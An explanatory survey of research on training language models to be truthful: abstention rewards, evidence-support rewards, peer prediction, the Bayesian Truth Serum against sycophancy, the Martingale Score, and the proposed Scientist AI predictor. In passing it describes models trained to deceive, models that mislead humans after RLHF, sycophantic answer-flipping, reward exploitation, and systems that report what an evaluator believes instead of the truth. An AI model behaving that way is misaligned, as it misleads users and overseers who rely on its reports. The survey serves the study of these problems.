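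An error of 21 points on unrelated questions is still large. One obstacle is that training can only reinforce confidence values the model outputs, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. If the model outputs 90% or more almost every time, training has few chances to reward it for outputting 60%.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

Most chatbot answers don't state a confidence percentage, but a chatbot can still decline to answer. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a model +1 for a correct answer, 0 for admitting uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average, so guessing earns more than admitting uncertainty only when p is above 50%.

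The training algorithm compares several attempts at the same question. If none is correct, any abstentions score above average and become more common. If some are correct, those become more common instead. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's average results across four question sets when it could consult retrieved documents.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original chatbot | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
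| RLHF | 42.9% | 49.6% | 7.5% |
| +1 if correct, −1 otherwise | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

TruthRL cut wrong answers by about two-thirds. It also produced fewer correct answers than the two-way reward, so whether it is better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. TruthRL's reward maximizes correct answers minus wrong ones, which is also Wei and colleagues' main measure, so its lead on that measure is unsurprising.

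The RLHF row is a rare before-and-after comparison with a checkable result, although the starting chatbot had already been through preference training. RLHF made the model somewhat more accurate when it was given documents, but without them its correct answers fell from 32.1% to 20.7% and its wrong answers rose from 53.1% to 57.8%. For Qwen2.5 7B without documents, both figures changed by only about one point.

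RLCR and TruthRL both use an answer key to determine what counts as correct. If the key repeats a mistake that experts make, a model trained with TruthRL loses a point for giving the right answer.

### Rewarding agreement with the evidence

*EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) puts less weight on matching the answer key. Models diagnosed heart conditions from hospital records and answered bar exam questions with the relevant legal passages provided. A separate classifier compared the model's written reasoning with each piece of evidence and estimated the probability that the evidence supported the reasoning and the probability that it contradicted it. The first probability minus the second, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, counted twice as much as correctness in the reward. A valid format earned a further point.

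After training on 3,700 intensive care cases, Llama 3.2 3B gave diagnoses that were correct and supported by the evidence 61.6% of the time, up from 31.8%. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its diagnoses that were right with the share of the patient's conditions it found, rose from 37.0 to 54.5. On the bar exam, the share of Llama 3.1 8B's correct answers that were supported by the evidence rose from 32.8% to 67.6%. The same kind of classifier supplied both the reward and the measure of support, so part of that gain may reflect reasoning written in a form the classifier recognizes. The F1 gain is more convincing because a different AI judge decided which diagnoses were right.

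EvidenceRL comes closer than the other methods to rewarding evidence tracking, because the same conclusion can score well with one set of documents and badly with another. If the documents clearly contradicted the accepted answer, a model that followed them could earn 2 points for support and none for correctness, while one that repeated the accepted answer could earn only 1 point. Tamo and colleagues didn't test such conflicts.

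However, the support score counts only the single piece of evidence with the strongest effect. If one section of a record supports the reasoning at +0.9 while two others contradict it at −0.7 and −0.6, the score is +0.9, although the average is negative. A model could get a high reward by building its argument on one favorable passage. On a disputed question, the reward would also favor whichever side's documents the developer supplied.

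### Predicting other models' answers

When there is no answer key, researchers can compare answers with one another. Peer prediction, which economists developed for surveys and crowdsourcing, rewards an answer for helping to predict what other respondents say. The reasoning is that an informed answer carries information about the world, and therefore about other answers. For example, someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong.

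Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied this to language models. A small model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer (the target) before and after reading another's (the source):

source's score = log P(target's answer, given source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

The source scores 0.92 if its answer raises the expert's estimate from 20% to 50%, and −0.69 if its answer lowers the estimate to 10%. Every model takes both roles in turn. Qiu and colleagues show that if all participants start with the same expectations about one another's answers, none can gain by lying while the others are honest. If their expectations differ, this is still approximately true when the group is large and varied enough.

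The researchers first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it with direct preference optimization on 120,000 pairs of answers, preferring the answer with the higher peer prediction score in each pair. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model had only 135 million parameters, and it worked better than using a judge model with 7 billion parameters to grade the answers directly. The same training hardly changed an ordinary Llama model, so the experiment shows that peer prediction can undo deliberately trained deception but doesn't show that it can make a normal chatbot more truthful.

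Qiu and colleagues also found that weak experts could use the method to identify the passage-answering model from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. The researchers describe that model as a realistic case of deception that emerged from RLHF, but bugs later found in its training make it a poor example of the usual RLHF process.

The scores are least reliable in the humanities and general knowledge, where a replacement for the answer key would be most useful. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. More capable experts didn't help. In a test on individual answers, the correlation with correctness was 0.19 for an expert with 500 million parameters and −0.16 for one with 7 billion. A 7-billion-parameter judge that graded answers directly reached 0.24.

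The method can also fail when many participants are deceptive. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest answers scored higher than deceptive ones when one participant was deceptive, but lower when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, honest answers usually still scored higher. A widespread misconception could cause the same failure even if every participant were honest, since repeating it would help predict what the other models say.

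### The Bayesian Truth Serum

A method that favored whatever most respondents say would only reproduce popular opinion. The Bayesian Truth Serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, can favor a minority. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. An answer then earns

ln(share who gave it / share the group predicted)

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, explain the idea with the standard example of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people who wrongly say yes expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg expect many others to get it wrong. Both groups predict a large majority for "yes", so "no" is more common than predicted.

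Suppose 35% of people answer "no" when everyone had predicted 23%. A "no" answer then scores ln(0.35/0.23), or about 0.42, and a "yes" answer scores ln(0.65/0.77), or about −0.17. The correct minority scores higher even though nobody has looked up the capital. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions, which gives respondents a reason to predict honestly.

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used this score to train a model, with the model's own responses as the crowd. For each true-or-false question, a user expressed an opinion and the model answered 64 times, each time also predicting what percentage would say "true". Unlike a penalty on agreement, this reward doesn't require a list of questions on which the user is wrong.

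Before training, SmolLM3 3B changed its answer in response to the user's opinion 23% of the time on 100 test questions. After training, it did so 4% of the time, and its accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Its accuracy without pressure fell by 2 points. The table compares the full reward with its parts and with a reward for correct answers.

| Reward | Change in answers that flipped | Change in accuracy under pressure |
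|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian Truth Serum | −19 points | +13 points |
| Surprisingly common answers only | +24 points | −29 points |
| Accurate predictions only | −14 points | +11 points |
| Correct answers | −18 points | +17 points |

Rewarding only surprisingly common answers made the model collapse toward a single answer. Rewarding only accurate predictions produced much of the full method's improvement, even though that reward doesn't depend on which answer the model gives. Mytsyk and colleagues can't explain the second result, so the full method's success is weak evidence that the truth serum works for the reason its theory gives.

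The results were weaker on other models. On the same questions, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B did not become significantly less sycophantic. Phi-3 improved significantly under only one of two prompts, and the researchers had hand-picked that version of the model. In longer conversations, all five models resisted pressure for more turns on average, but the change was statistically significant for only three. The researchers ran each experiment once. Fine-tuning SmolLM3 on examples with correct answers reduced its flips to 1% with about one-eightieth of the computation.

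### When the respondents are copies

Prelec's guarantee applies when each respondent has some information of their own. People asked about Philadelphia, for example, have read different books and taken different trips. But the 64 responses all come from one set of weights and one prompt, and differ only because of random sampling. Mytsyk and colleagues therefore define the "truth" that respondents hold as the model's own belief, and write that their results "say nothing about correctness".

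If a model firmly believes a misconception, it will repeat it in all 64 responses and predict in each that the others will too. Each response then earns ln(1/1), which is zero, and training changes nothing. A group of responses that always gave the opposite of the model's belief would earn as much as an honest group. Mytsyk and colleagues expect training to avoid this because a chatbot starts out close to honest.

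Early in training, the reward could also complicate acceptability tracking by encouraging the model to contradict whatever it thinks the public believes. The prompt asked the model what percentage of *people* would say "true", but the reward compared this prediction with the model's own 64 answers. Suppose the model rejects a popular myth in 90% of its answers and expects 40% of people to reject it. Rejecting the myth earns 0.81. But if it accepts a well-known fact in 90% of its answers and expects 95% of people to accept it, denying the fact earns 0.69 and accepting it earns −0.05. The part of the score that rewards accurate predictions should gradually reduce this incentive to contradict the public by bringing the predictions closer to the model's own answers.

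### Can anyone predict the change of mind?

Other tests don't require a crowd. A rational forecaster who gives a claim a 70% probability shouldn't expect further thought to raise or lower that figure on average. New evidence might have a 60% chance of raising it to 90% and a 40% chance of lowering it to 40%, but the average is still 70%. Statisticians call this the martingale property. If someone can predict that a forecaster's estimates will rise or fall on average, the forecaster should already have adjusted them.

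He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this property into a measure of reasoning. They have an AI judge read a model's reasoning and estimate its belief before and after each step, then fit

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant

The slope, M, should be zero. With a slope of 0.1, a belief that starts at 80% rises on average by 5 points more than one that starts at 30%. A positive slope is therefore a sign of entrenchment, in which reasoning moves the model's belief further toward the side it started on.

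He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on forecasting questions, opinions from an online forum where people invite others to change their minds, and decisions about which research papers a conference should accept. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for research papers and 0.103 for the forum opinions, which often involve values. A prompt that encouraged critical thinking lowered the overall average only from 0.075 to 0.072.

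A positive slope doesn't always mean bias. If a model's first estimates were too close to 50%, sound reasoning would move them outward and make M positive. That should also improve its forecasts, but He and colleagues found that a slope further from zero went with worse Brier scores on forecasting questions. They found no such relationship for the research papers.

The score can detect biased reasoning on questions nobody can settle, but it misses bad initial judgments, because a model that never revised its judgments would get a perfect score of zero.

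The martingale property is still useful for studying acceptability, because a rational reasoner's changes in confidence should not be predictable from anything it already knew, including who approves of a claim. Researchers could survey the public about a set of disputed claims, then check whether models tend to become more confident in the approved ones as they reason. If they do, the reasoning is biased toward approval, and researchers can show this without knowing which claims are true.

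### Shared misconceptions

Different models often make the same mistakes, so using several of them may not solve the problem with copies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4%.

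Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested five open models with up to 235 billion parameters, asking each model every question 25 times. No method of combining the answers consistently beat a single answer, and on forecasting questions every method performed at chance. The models were better at predicting how other models would answer than at judging which answer was correct. A model would need that skill to track acceptability, but the test doesn't show that models use it to decide what to say.

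They also tried choosing the answer that was more common than the models had predicted, which is the truth serum's rule. On 35 difficult expert questions, the main text reports that the *opposite* answer was right 80% of the time. An appendix describes large gains from the method on the same benchmark, but the paper's tables contradict that claim. Shared facts can't fully explain why models agree, because some pairs agreed more often than chance when Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed them random strings of characters and made them pick a letter from A to D.

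Agreement between models is more informative in some fields. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that consensus among different models was the best available way to choose between candidate answers on several reasoning benchmarks, because the models' errors were less correlated. Calculation mistakes can produce many different wrong numbers, so models that make them are less likely to agree than models that repeat the same popular misconception. Discussion between models may not help. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), groups of small models that exchanged views sometimes confidently agreed on false claims.

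Outcomes are better than agreement for correcting a misconception that models share, since the result of an election or a clinical trial doesn't depend on what any model believes. But few contested claims have an outcome that arrives in time for training. For the rest, developers would have to rely on good habits carrying over from the questions that do. RLCR's improvement on unrelated datasets is encouraging, but those questions also had settled answers that few people would object to. Developers also need judges for essays, advice and conversation, and unless developers prevent it, those judges will keep rewarding opinions they like on questions that no outcome can settle.

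## Training a predictor to separate what is said from what is true

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his research organization, LawZero, propose Scientist AI, a system that would not be rewarded for pleasing a judge. Its core is a predictor that takes a statement and returns the probability that the statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the predictor gives a 5% probability that it will rain in Montreal on January 1, 2030.

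*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in detail. The predictor differs from a chatbot in its data and its training goal.

### Recording who said what

Ordinary training text mixes measurements, opinions, jokes and lies without marking which is which. Bengio and colleagues would first convert it into two kinds of record. A factual record contains a direct measurement, the output of a computer program or a proven theorem. Nearly everything else becomes a communication act, which records what a named source said, where and when. For example, one such record would be that the Flat Earth Society claimed in its FAQ in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. The record is true because the society did make the claim, even though the claim is false.

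The predictor then has to explain why sources say what they say, using latent variables, which are possible facts that the data don't record directly. Whenever a source asserts X, one of the latent variables must be "X is true". A second trained component, the Explainer, proposes other possible causes, such as that the author was joking.

Training adjusts the probabilities of these variables so that together they account for the records. In the simplest case,

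P(source asserts X) = P(X) × P(source asserts X if true) + P(not X) × P(source asserts X if false)

If a source is more likely to assert X when X is true, raising P(X) makes the record of that assertion less surprising, so training raises P(X). Measurements and conflicting reports can lower it again. The goal is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a broad set of starting assumptions and all the records. Training must not depend on the effects of the predictor's answers, including whether anybody likes them.

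To query the predictor, a user enters a claim in the same form as the factual records. A user can enter "The Earth constantly accelerates upward" to ask whether the claim is true, or "The FAQ states that the Earth constantly accelerates upward" to ask only whether the FAQ says so. The predictor can answer immediately or average over several explanations. For example, if a drug trial has a 60% chance of being sound, and the drug is 90% likely to work if the trial is sound and 50% likely otherwise, the drug has a 74% chance of working overall. A separate layer can withhold an answer if the predictor estimates that giving it would cause serious harm.

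### When one source copies another

Separating claims from their sources should prevent repetition from counting as evidence. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and each source is right 80% of the time. One source asserting the claim raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%, and a second, independent source asserting it raises them to 16 to 1, or 94%. If the second source only copied the first, the probability stays at 80%.

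| Records | Share of sources asserting X | Probability that X is true |
|---|---|---|
| One source asserts X | 100% | 80% |
| Two independent sources assert X | 100% | 94% |
| Two sources assert X, and the second copied the first | 100% | 80% |
| Two sources assert X, with a 50% chance that the second copied | 100% | 86% |
| One source and nine copies assert X, and one independent source denies it | 91% | 50% |

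A system that imitated common speech would follow the middle column. In the last row, it would assert X ten times out of eleven, although the evidence is evenly balanced. Real language models may do better, because working out what is true helps them predict text.

The predictor would have to infer the copying from clues such as dates, shared wording and patterns of agreement. On yes-or-no questions, two independent sources that are each right 80% of the time should agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If they agree much more often, something other than the truth connects them, which could be copying or a shared prejudice.

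### What the accuracy claim assumes

Bengio and colleagues argue that with enough data and computation, the predictor would be accurate, meaning that it would approach the posterior, interpret questions as intended, and rarely be confident where the posterior is not. The posterior itself can be wrong if the data are poor.

The proof that unjustified confidence becomes rare assumes that the predictor converges on the posterior for the questions people ask. The result follows almost immediately from this assumption, because unjustified confidence is a gap between the predictor and the posterior. The proof therefore doesn't show that a real training run would converge, and calculating the exact posterior is usually impossible in practice.

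They also assume that factual questions keep their ordinary meaning in fields where almost every record is a communication act. This is plausible because today's language models handle meaning well, but understanding a sentence doesn't guarantee that the model's variable for it tracks whether it is true.

The assumption most relevant to social acceptability is that facts will usually explain the records better than speech alone. Bengio and colleagues reason that states of the world cause people's beliefs, so one fact about a chemical compound can explain what many different sources say about it. This reasoning is convincing when the sources have had some contact with the evidence. But most people who say that the Sun is yellow have never seen it from space, and their statements depend more on what others say than on the Sun's color.

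### When sources share a prejudice

If most sources assert whatever respectable people accept, the variable labeled "X is true" might come to represent "respectable people say X", because that predicts the records better. The predictor would then track social acceptability even though nobody had rewarded it for doing so. Similarly, a probe can detect common belief instead of truth.

Bengio and colleagues don't discuss this exact case, but they respond to the general worry that a variable could acquire the wrong meaning. They argue that because the same words name both the fact and the content of every claim about it, the variable has to fit paraphrases, translations, contradictions, measurements and logical consequences across many periods and languages. A variable with a different meaning would fit some of these records but conflict with others, and it would require a more complicated model,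 which the starting assumptions penalize. The predictor also doesn't have to accept a scientific consensus, because published theories enter the data as communication acts and have to compete to explain the observations.

This answer works well where measurements exist or respectable opinion has changed. Educated Europeans in 2000 disagreed with those in 1500 about whether the Earth moves, but planetary observations from both periods support the same conclusion. The answer is weaker where measurements are few and respectable opinion has long been uniform. "What scientific academies say" is also a simple, consistent pattern that appears in many languages, so a model may need little extra complexity to represent it.

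Even if the variable keeps its intended meaning, the predictor has to decide how much to trust sources that agree. If ten independent sources, each right 80% of the time, all assert a claim that started at even odds, its probability rises to 99.9999%. But if there is a 10% chance that a shared prejudice would make all ten assert the claim whether or not it is true, their agreement raises its probability to only 66%. It also raises the probability of the prejudice from 10% to 67%.

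A predictor that reasons this way can discount a suspicious consensus. But the result depends heavily on the initial 10%, which the ten reports can't establish. To estimate it, the predictor needs similar cases where later measurements showed whether the sources were right.

Bengio and colleagues suggest checking whether a predictor gives consistent answers to questions about a fact and questions about what people say about it. A simulated world would allow a stricter test. Researchers would know every fact in it and could give the sources a shared prejudice. By varying how many measurements the predictor receives, they could find out how much direct evidence it needs before its judgment of "X is true" follows the facts instead of the prejudice.

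### Who decides what counts as a fact

Approval could also enter through the factual records, which training treats as certain. These are supposed to be measurements, computations and proofs, but Bengio and colleagues also let designers give some scientific statements factual status. Their example of a verified fact is that the Earth orbits the Sun, and LawZero includes the statement that smoking increases the risk of lung cancer. The evidence for the smoking statement is overwhelming, but it is a conclusion from many studies, not a direct measurement.

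A designer in 1543 might have recorded it as a fact that the Sun goes round the Earth, and the predictor would then have had to fit every astronomical observation to that claim. It would be safer to record scientific conclusions as communication acts and let the predictor work out their probability from the underlying data. If the method works, the predictor should still be nearly certain that smoking causes cancer.

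For a moral claim such as "torture is wrong", the data would record that someone said it, but Bengio and colleagues don't promise that the predictor would determine whether it is true. Their argument that the predictor would be accurate covers only claims that are definitely true or false.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

A variable that should mean "X is true" but comes to mean "people say X" is one form of a broader problem called eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to train a capable AI system to honestly report what it believes, including about things its trainers can't observe. The human simulator in the vault thought experiment fails because it reports only what people would conclude from the video. A proper scoring rule can't fix this on its own, because computing the score requires knowing what really happened.

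Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They use the term "evaluation simulator" for a system that says what its evaluator would believe, and prove two results about when training produces one.

One result is that every sufficiently capable system that always maximizes its expected reward becomes an evaluation simulator if the evaluator's mistakes follow a pattern it can learn. Suppose such a system gives a claim a 70% chance of being true but expects the evaluator to mark it false 90% of the time. It will answer "false", because that earns the reward 90% of the time and answering "true" earns it only 10%. Random mistakes do not necessarily have this effect.

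More surprisingly, a model can learn to report what its evaluator believes instead of what is true even when the evaluator makes no mistakes during training. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to judge code from an engineer's labels. If every label is right, a model that reports whether the code works earns the same reward as one that reports what the engineer would conclude, so a training method that favors neither may produce either one. Their reports differ only later, on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

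The paper's title is stronger than this theorem, which shows that honesty isn't guaranteed, not that it is impossible or even unlikely. The theorem applies only to training methods that don't favor one system over another when both perform equally well in training. A method that used evidence from a model's internal workings might favor one. The framework also assumes that the system and its trainers describe the world with the same variables, which may not be true of real systems. The result about patterned mistakes further assumes that the system's answers affect only its reward.

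### Does Scientist AI escape the result?

Friedl and colleagues write that their results also apply to systems like Scientist AI. (Francis Rhys Ward is an author of both papers.) The result about patterned mistakes doesn't apply directly, because no evaluator grades the predictor's answers, and people's mistakes enter the data as things for it to explain.

Whether the other theorem applies depends on the training objective. Bengio and colleagues require an objective that only the Bayesian posterior can satisfy perfectly, including on questions about latent variables. Such an objective would not be indifferent, so the theorem would not apply. In practice, though, nobody can calculate that posterior, so developers have to score the predictor by how well it explains the records. If "X is true" and "respectable people say X" explain the records equally well, training may be indifferent between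 them, and the theorem may then apply.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their design only partly solves the problem. The Explainer has to put its latent variables into words, and training penalizes explanations whose probabilities don't support the conclusion, but the model could still have knowledge that it can't express in words. The two papers also define honesty differently. Friedl and colleagues define an honest system as one that gives the answer it considers most likely, whereas Bengio and colleagues define an honest predictor as one that approximates the posterior.

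The main theorem about Scientist AI concerns predictors that could cause serious harm through many coordinated errors, and it doesn't address this gap. For example, if at most one in a million predictors with similar training scores were dangerous, and training made dangerous ones at most 100 times as common, the chance of producing one would be at most 1 in 10,000. But the data themselves could push the predictor toward respectable opinion, so that bias doesn't require a rare coincidence.

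### What researchers have tested

Scientist AI is still mostly theory. Bengio and colleagues report no experiments and haven't specified a complete procedure for sorting the records. LawZero's research page listed no trained predictor in late November 2026. In an April interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Bengio said the next year or two would require a lot of engineering. LawZero had raised about $35 million by then, but a predictor on the scale of the leading models would cost billions.

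Experiments with ordinary language models show why labeling sources may not be enough. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on documents that flagged a claim as false, and the models then treated the claim as true. According to a news report, *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, this happened even when the documents supposedly came from a debunked conspiracy website. One claim was that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 meters in 2024, and the models predicted that he would easily beat someone who runs the distance in 12 seconds. Adding specific corrections, such as the real winner's name, reduced belief in the claims only to 39.9% on average.

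The result shows that a warning about a source doesn't always stop a model from absorbing the source's claims. It doesn't refute the design of Scientist AI, because the models tested had no separate variable for whether a claim was true.

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) had more success with labels that describe the judge. They trained Qwen2.5 7B to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, while endorsing it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on the judge's suggestibility, which the label gave. At test time, the label described a kind of judge the model had never seen in training, one who gave no credit for endorsing a wrong answer.

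The rate of false endorsements averaged 21.6%, compared with 47.9% after training without labels and 47.6% with randomly shuffled labels. But three of the nine runs failed. The task was also easier than finding the truth when all the judges are mistaken, because the less suggestible judges in training already rewarded rejecting a wrong answer more than endorsing it, and the model only had to extend that pattern.

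In a second experiment, Harris and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on slanted political writing, with labels describing the slant, and then asked it for unbiased answers. It was even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without the labels. The original model had scored 82.0%, so the labels prevented only part of the drop caused by the slanted data.

Even an accurate predictor would not ensure that a chatbot built on it gives accurate answers. The chatbot has to turn the predictor's probabilities into sentences, and if developers train that step on people's ratings, its answers could drift toward what raters like to hear. Bengio and colleagues require explicit, audited rules for choosing what to release, but they leave the design of complete agents for later. If developers displayed the predictor's probability beside each answer, users could at least see when the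 two disagreed.
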